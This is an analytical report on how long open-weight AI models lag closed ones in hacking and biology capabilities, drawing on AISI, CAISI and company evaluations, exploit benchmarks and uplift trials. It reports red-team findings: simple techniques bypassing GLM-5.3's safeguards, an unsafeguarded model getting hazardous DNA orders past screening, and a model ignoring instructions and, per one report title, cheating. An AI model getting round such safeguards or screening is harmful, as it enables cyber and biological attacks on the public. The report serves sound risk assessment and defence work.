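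Two testers can get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, while the official scores were about 69% and 85%. Comparing CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with the official scores would add about six points to the closed models' lead, which is why the 17-benchmark study avoids mixing the two sets of scores where possible.

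According to scaling01, Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than the American models and needs more tokens to reach the same answer, so a small token budget probably lengthens the measured lag. Scaffolding built around a closed model probably lengthens it too. An attacker who has downloaded a model can choose the token budget and write scaffolding to suit the model. A lag measured with a small budget or with scaffolding that doesn't suit the model therefore overstates the warning time against a patient attacker with money to spend.

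### Averages and best cases

Even an accurate average can mislead defenders, because they need to be ready for the open-weight model that arrives soonest. The six ECI lags given earlier for individual releases run from 1.1 to 8.5 months and average 4.3. Defenders who planned on 4.3 months would have been late for three of the six releases.

An average over skills also hides the differences between them. In Doubleword's data the average lag is nearly five months, but the coding lag is only one or two months. If a dangerous capability depends mainly on coding, the average overstates the warning time by roughly three to four months. But a capability that needs several skills can spread only once open models have caught up on all of them, so the shortest lag is not always the right one to use.

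### Closed models that exist but are unreleased

Most published estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. If its developer had the model before then, the actual lag is longer than the estimate.

Mythos Preview illustrates how much this can matter. Anthropic's employees had access from February 24, 2026, selected outside organisations from April 7, and the public never got that version. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, very close to the 160 of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by November 4. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are about equally capable, the lag up to that date depends on the starting point:

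- 148 days from the public release of Fable 5
- 211 days from the limited release of Mythos Preview
- 253 days from the start of internal access

Between February 24 and April 7, only Anthropic and anyone it chose to tell could use the extra time.

Mythos Preview greatly changed scaling01's forward-looking estimate of the lag, but it didn't affect the backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3, which was 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored well below Mythos Preview. For the forward-looking estimate, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and expected them to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result suggests that this date was too late, although that result is on the Progress Index, which is a different scale from the ECI.

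The measured lag could also shrink without open-weight developers getting any faster, if closed developers now hold their best models back for longer. In July 2026, scaling01 believed this was happening and that the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would end talk of Chinese models catching up. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released.

Cloutier and colleagues add that long delays before release are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate the equivalent delay for Mythos at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February and counting to the release of Fable 5. Measuring from the end of training rather than from release would lengthen the lag from about 16 months to 23 for GPT-4's level, and from under five months to under nine for Fable 5's level.

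### Whether the lag has narrowed

The lag has narrowed since GPT-4. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on general benchmarks and WeirdML, but under five months to match Fable 5 on the Progress Index. The lag still falls by more than half when counted from the end of training, so the time models spend unreleased does not explain the difference.

Since DeepSeek-R1, the lag has clearly shortened in coding and probably shortened for agent tasks of the kind that public tests cover. There is no good evidence that it has shortened for unfamiliar tasks. On private benchmarks it seems to have grown, though part of the increase may be due to open-weight models missing from those benchmarks.

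The 17-benchmark study came out before Kimi K3, but one later result is consistent with it. In July 2026, scaling01 reported that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier when its weights came out. Defenders who don't know which test a dangerous capability most resembles would be safer planning on a lag of three months or less.

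## Cyber tests of open-weight and closed models

Two governments and several companies have given open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, so defenders don't have to guess the hacking lag from scores in mathematics or office work. Most of the lags in these tests are between four and eight months, longer than the two to three months Raschka found for the latest models on a general index.

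The tests cover finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), building exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of a machine) and carrying an attack through a whole network. A model can be close to the frontier at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 but first published a figure for the lag in July 2026. It chose two models that might each have been the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out: DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI compared each with earlier closed models that performed about as well.

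Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years and 8 required more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. It did so at all four levels, though the top level has only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

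The token budget did not affect these lags. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were the closest matches.

The other part, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on this test.

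AISI's headline range of four to seven months combines two results for GLM-5.2, one from the short tasks and one from the simulated network, so it is not a margin of error.

The corresponding range for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. AISI used 70 tasks instead of 96 to make the new results comparable with the old ones, which makes it more likely that the lag really shrank. But the two ranges overlap, and outsiders can't check the 2025 evaluations because they were internal.

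UK AISI also estimates that, before Mythos Preview, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which model AISI left out of the calculation. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks roughly 1.7 to 3.3 times as long as those the best open-weight models can.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their own developers, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4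 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the refusals did not stop AISI from completing its tests.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-defended company. However, AISI did not tune its setup to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

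The most important limit of AISI's lag estimate is that it only describes how quickly open-weight models caught up with older closed models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI says the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

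### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and combined the results of several hacking benchmarks into one score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking skills and with GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities. Opus 4.6 was four months older than GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.2 was six months older. On these tests, a defender who relied on the overall lag would have expected GLM-5.2's hacking skills two months after they actually arrived.

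One of CAISI's benchmarks was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. This is roughly the position of an attacker who has seen a security update that many users have not yet installed.

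ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate achievements, such as crashing the program. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the machine. A model can therefore score 30% without building a single complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But the model never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which don't state a malicious purpose. These results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, without removing its refusals.

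AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but far below the best American models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

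On the same benchmark, GLM-5.2 scores three points higher here than in CAISI's own report, so small differences between scores from different reports mean little. The overall estimate for Kimi K3 is rougher than for other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in three of ten runs and averaging 22 steps. Kimi K3's weights came out on July 27, 111 days after Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview. The lag was therefore less than four months when measured by the first completed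 attack, though Kimi K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview's average progress.

A single completion matters more to defenders than the average, since an attacker can try again. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. But that rate is uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. In a real network, failed attempts might also alert someone.

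The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public can't normally use the closed models without these safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore get more help from an open-weight model, even one that scores much lower.

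### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The joint assessment released on July 23 gave reason to conclude that open-weight models were far from building complete exploits, but that conclusion was out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and the weights were available by early September.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to Baptista and Chen in Reuters. That is well above Kimi K3's 32.2% and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Closed models had improved by then, and Z.ai's figure for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was 78.0%. GLM-5.3 therefore lagged Mythos Preview's limited release by only four to five months, but scored more than 20 points below Mythos 5.

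Two government bodies also tested GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Anthropic's researchers. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 is also more than double the government scores for GLM-5.2.

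Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both can build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The 1.5-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. But a test of this size would also often miss a real difference of three or four points.

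Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 as a hosted service or download it and leave its refusals in place.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous and poorly safeguarded helps its business. It also designed the comparison and supplied the closed model, which few outsiders can use. However, the findings are also poor advertising for Anthropic, because they suggest that anyone can download a model as good at building exploits as one it had restricted. The government tests support the finding that GLM-5.3 was a large advance, but they do not directly confirm that it equals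 Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular found a smaller advance on longer attacks. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which require a model to choose a route through a network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The company had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was announced about eight months after GPT-5.2, which is twice the lag for exploits.

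### Estimates that combine many tests

GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. In October 2026, Barry reported that its score matched the closed frontier's from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before the August announcement was January or February 2026, when nobody outside Anthropic had Mythos Preview yet. This can be consistent with Anthropic's result, because a model can match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still be further behind on an index that includes other hacking skills.

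*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a 2026 study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. Ten professional security experts took part, so Lyptus could relate the models' results to the time people need. With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. The open-weight GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, was 5.7 months behind.

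By coincidence, the time horizon has also taken 5.7 months to double since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If GLM-5 was one doubling behind, it could handle tasks that take an expert roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as the tasks the best closed models could handle.

Lyptus also reran GPT-5.3-Codex on the tasks it had failed, with a larger budget of ten million tokens. Its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate time horizons have grown since 2024, that increase would take about ten months, much longer than GLM-5's lag. If an open-weight model gained as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to pay for them could do more with it than the best closed models managed on the smaller budget. It's uncertain whether open-weight models do gain that much. AISI gave GLM-5.2 up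 to 100 million tokens per run on the simulated network, and it still stalled around step 11.

*SoK* (2026), a review of what AI can do in software vulnerability research, reports the longest lags. On 12 security benchmarks, open-weight models typically matched closed models' scores about eight months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. The review also dates when any system, public or not, first did each type of security work at a given standard. For finding flaws and confirming that they are real, open-weight models reached a capable standard about ten months later and an expert standard about a year later. They were also 10 to 12 months behind at repairing flaws and checking the repairs, though the review infers some of these figures.

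The table below lists the main estimates.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| Simulated network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Combined hacking score (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Time horizon (*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*) | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 4–5, from Mythos Preview's limited release |
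| Cyber ECI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| 12 security benchmarks (*SoK*) | several | 8 (5.4–10.0) |

These figures give only modest support to the idea that the hacking lag has shrunk since 2025. AISI is the only tester that has compared the two periods using the same tasks, and it found a clear reduction. But the lag Epoch AI found for GLM-5.3, a newer model than any AISI used, falls within AISI's range for 2025.

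### Why the lag depends on the skill

Finding flaws is the cyber skill most like ordinary programming. A model can go through a large program piece by piece and often confirm a suspected flaw by making the program crash. Developers already train their models heavily to read and test code, so open-weight models probably pick up much of this skill as they improve at programming. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws. Z.ai reported in the same announcement that GLM-5.3 was more than 20 points behind Mythos 5 at building exploits.

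That result may make open-weight models look better at finding new flaws than they are. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and examined the runs in which GLM-5.3 found them. In about 80% of these runs, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes supported a finding it had already made. It repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily favour either group. But a model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous, and comparing code with a remembered version won't help it find a flaw that was in the original.

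An exploit gives an attacker control only if every part of it works, so a model can improve for a long time without producing a complete exploit, then start producing many. Closed models went through this change quickly in early 2026. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 could find flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview did far better. Open-weight models followed the same pattern a few months later. Kimi K3 earned almost a third of the credit on ExploitBench without producing a complete exploit, and the next strong open-weight model could build complete exploits.

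This makes the exploit lag hard to predict. While open-weight models are below the threshold, a defender sees a large score gap and may expect a long wait. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's exploit skills were so far behind its general ones in part because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples. If this is an obstacle, GLM-5.3 shows that an open-weight developer can overcome it.

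Long attacks add the problem of keeping going. If every step were equally hard and a failure ended the attack, the chance of completing the 32-step attack would be:

chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one step)^32

A model that succeeds at 93% of steps would complete the attack about one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, while one that succeeds at 98.7% would complete it about two times in three, like the best closed models. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models can recover from mistakes, but the calculation shows how a modest difference in reliability can become a large difference in results. It also helps explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model did better on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or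 open-ended research.

The relevant lag for defenders depends on what they are protecting. For software with known flaws, they should plan on four to five months, the time open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Operators of company networks may have closer to seven or eight months before an open-weight model can reliably do what today's best closed models can. They shouldn't count on all of that time, because Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack less than four months after Mythos Preview became available to outsiders.

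Even a well-chosen lag measures only the time between model releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an analysis of who benefits when developers hold back weights, distinguishes this lag from the time a skilled attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. An attacker who can do the missing steps by hand, for example, does not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

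## Biological capabilities after the warnings of 2025

In May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a new closed model might help people make biological weapons. More than a year has passed, so biology offers a second test of whether the lag works as a warning. The result is less clear than for hacking. Nobody appears to have published a measured lag for either model, and the evidence only narrows it to somewhere between almost nothing and about a year. Meanwhile, the US government still hadn't finished updating its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders a year after the deadline.

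### What the two companies announced

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, its first model under the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Its policy requires ASL-3 if a model reaches a certain level of ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic has not yet established that the model is far enough below that level. The second condition applied to Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3 and might relax the protections if further tests showed that it didn't. It had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

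The new safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous prompts and answers. They target long, step-by-step help with weapons and are not meant to stop someone looking up a single fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it hard to steal a file as large as the weights unnoticed. These safeguards do not prevent misuse of an open-weight model with the same abilities.

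On July 17, OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk.

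In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent was better than the company's earlier models at fixing laboratory protocols that contained deliberate errors, but it scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, all the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biology tests for AI models, examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. It found that the model performed about as well as the older o3, except on tasks that involve searching and combining many sources. On ten such questions, ChatGPT agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought that it would mainly help people with laboratory experience and that its mistakes could still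 set a semi-experienced person back by months.

These announcements are a poor starting point for measuring a lag. Both companies were reporting that they could no longer be confident a model was safe, which is less clear-cut than whether a hacking model produces a working exploit. OpenAI said it could almost have made the same announcement one model earlier.

### When open-weight models caught up

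The most direct comparison comes from tests OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on May 28, six days after Opus 4 and 50 days before ChatGPT agent. Judged by this test alone, the lag was close to zero, and anyone could already download a comparable model when OpenAI gave its warning.

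That is probably too pessimistic. The best open-weight and closed models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test could barely distinguish them. The test also covers the kind of knowledge on which SecureBio found ChatGPT agent no better than o3. ChatGPT agent's new ability was researching a question across many sources, and the comparison does not show when open-weight models could do that.

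A finding by the safety nonprofit SaferAI also gives a rough upper limit on the lag. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so GLM-5.2 should be level with closed models from around the start of 2026, and therefore ahead of those from mid-2025. GLM-5.2's weights came out on June 16, 2026, so if SaferAI is right, open-weight models matched Opus 4 within about 13 months of its release (390 days) and ChatGPT agent within about 11 months (334 days). The lag may have been much shorter, since an earlier open-weight model could already have matched them.

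SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a more precise figure, putting closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. This should not count as a measurement, because the paper does not tie the figure to any biology test. The figure is the same as Epoch AI's estimate for general capabilities.

Government tests don't settle the matter either. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, its biology test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI's closest test of biological ability was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, with standard errors of about two points. Like OpenAI's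 hands-on test, GPQA has become too easy to show much about which model is ahead.

A harder test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, asks about problems in real laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who took the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's closed June 2026 model scored 68% on questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

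SecureBio also combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. It runs every model under identical settings and covers models from nine companies, so the index would be a good basis for measuring the lag in biology if it included enough open-weight models.

The safeguards that Anthropic added because it was worried about Opus 4 would still make it hard to tell when an open-weight model caught up with it. Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, Opus 4 cannot score more than 10%, and a weak open-weight model could appear to match it. When SecureBio scores only the questions a model answers, Opus 4 does better than GPT-5.5, but the few questions Opus 4 answered may be easier than the rest. To measure the lag properly, a tester would need access to a version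 of Opus 4 that doesn't refuse.

Unlike the general-purpose models discussed above, some specialised biology models have no lag, because the leading ones were open-weight from the start. In a 2026 *Science* study, King and colleagues adapted two models trained on genomes, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Because both models are open-weight, there was no earlier closed model to serve as a warning. However, the work required expert researchers and extensive laboratory testing, which a novice could not have supplied.

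### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Such screening is an obvious use of warning time because a would-be attacker still needs the material, however good the instructions are and whichever model they came from.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published a screening framework in 2023, and an update was due in August 2025, weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A year later the update was still unfinished, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. By then GLM-5.2 had been available for about two months. Even if open-weight models took the full 11 to 13 months to match the 2025 systems, that was not long enough for the US government to finish revising the framework. CSIS wants the new version to cover private laboratories as well as public ones.

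The UK government's screening guidance, from October 2024, was voluntary and predated both warnings. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, but companies would not have to comply until the European Parliament and the member states had adopted it. The proposal came seven months after Opus 4, which is fast for legislation but slow compared with most estimates of the lag.

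Screening rules may also need to become stricter as models improve. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could usually get a hazardous order past one commercial screening program. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, and the version with safeguards refused the task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which includes evading screening among its tests, recommends that developers suppress this skill in all models. It suggests that some other sensitive skills could remain available to users whose identity has been checked, which is possible only with hosted models.

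Closed developers have been quicker to change their products. Over three months while SecureBio was preparing its study of refusals in 52 models, Google tightened the filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests rose by almost 30%. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. One alternative to refusals is to filter training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

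Some defenders have also gained better tools. OpenAI supplied a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to biodefence organisations in 2026, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). Anthropic similarly gave software defenders early access to Mythos Preview, but vaccines and mask stockpiles take far longer to produce than software patches. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, judged in 2026 that capabilities were still advancing faster than governance.

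### Whether test scores predict real uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with what they would otherwise have, usually just the internet. The 2025 warnings rested mainly on how models did in tests, and SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

Models clearly help novices with written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer questions from eight biology benchmarks. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they lost some of the value of the models' advice even when they only had to write down an answer.

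Another study, summarised by CSIS, found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The difference in probability is smaller than this ratio of odds suggests. If 20% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have done so, which is 2.7 times the share.

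In the laboratory, however, the largest trial so far found no clear benefit from language models. Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core workflow, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Across the pooled individual tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

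Sceptics are right that the models made no measurable difference in the lab, even though models had by then beaten experts on written tests. But the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. With about 76 people in each group and so few finishing, it would usually have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably better. The novices sometimes followed wrong advice or lacked the basic skills to use good advice, and someone with training might not have either problem.

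Trained people may well be a greater concern than novices. For the system card of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs plan how to carry out a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. No comparable trial appears to have tested experts in a laboratory. CSIS argues that the same advice helps people more if they already have equipment, materials and colleagues, so a single test score cannot show how dangerous a model is.

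SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* concludes that policymakers should not expect a biological warning as clear as the one Mythos Preview gave about hacking. Biological uplift will probably increase gradually, and harm also depends on physical work that software tests don't measure. SecureBio wants guaranteed access to frontier models for independent testers, and standard tests so that results can be compared over time. It does not think these measures would settle who should declare a model too dangerous.

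The developers' position has become somewhat firmer. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the safeguards on recent Claude models as a response to evidence that such models could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic has not placed Claude Opus 4.8 in its next category, which covers help for experts seeking new biological weapons. OpenAI still classes GPT-5.5 as High. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its equivalent threshold but has added safeguards as a precaution.

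The laboratory trial is the best available check on the 2025 warnings because it tested models of the same generation. It suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI issued their warnings before their models could help a novice much with laboratory work. That would give defenders extra time, because an open-weight model that matches Opus 4 would not yet pose the danger the companies warned about. But that extra time began in the summer of 2025, and nobody has shown how much is left.

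## When a capability counts as having arrived

The lags measured so far end on the day an open-weight model's weights were released. Defenders need to know when a capability arrives, meaning when people who intend harm can use it in practice. That date is earlier than the release if attackers get past a closed model's safeguards, and later if the open-weight model costs too much for them to run.

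GLM-5.3 shows how much the choice of date matters. On September 29, 2026, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By then, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month, and those of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, had been public since June.

### Seven possible dates

At least seven events could count as the arrival of a capability:

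1. A developer has a model with the capability but uses it only internally.
2. The developer announces the capability.
3. Vetted outsiders get access to the model.
4. The public gets access, with safeguards in place.
5. Attackers find ways past the safeguards.
6. Anyone can download a model with the capability.
7. Running such a model becomes cheap enough for many people.

A capability that exists only inside a company is dangerous mainly if an employee misuses it or someone steals the weights. Mythos Preview spent six weeks at this stage. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and launched a programme for defenders to use it (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). An announcement mostly helps defenders, who learn what to prepare for, but attackers and rival developers also learn what is possible.

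The public got Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same general capability, with safeguards on June 9. It is harder to establish when safeguards fail, because attackers who get past them have good reason to keep quiet.

Z.ai went through these stages much faster with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, it gave access only to selected security partners and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have no end date for their restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits.

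Baptista and Chen list trained refusals, request screening and monitoring as protections for GLM-5.3, but only the trained refusals carried over to downloaded copies.

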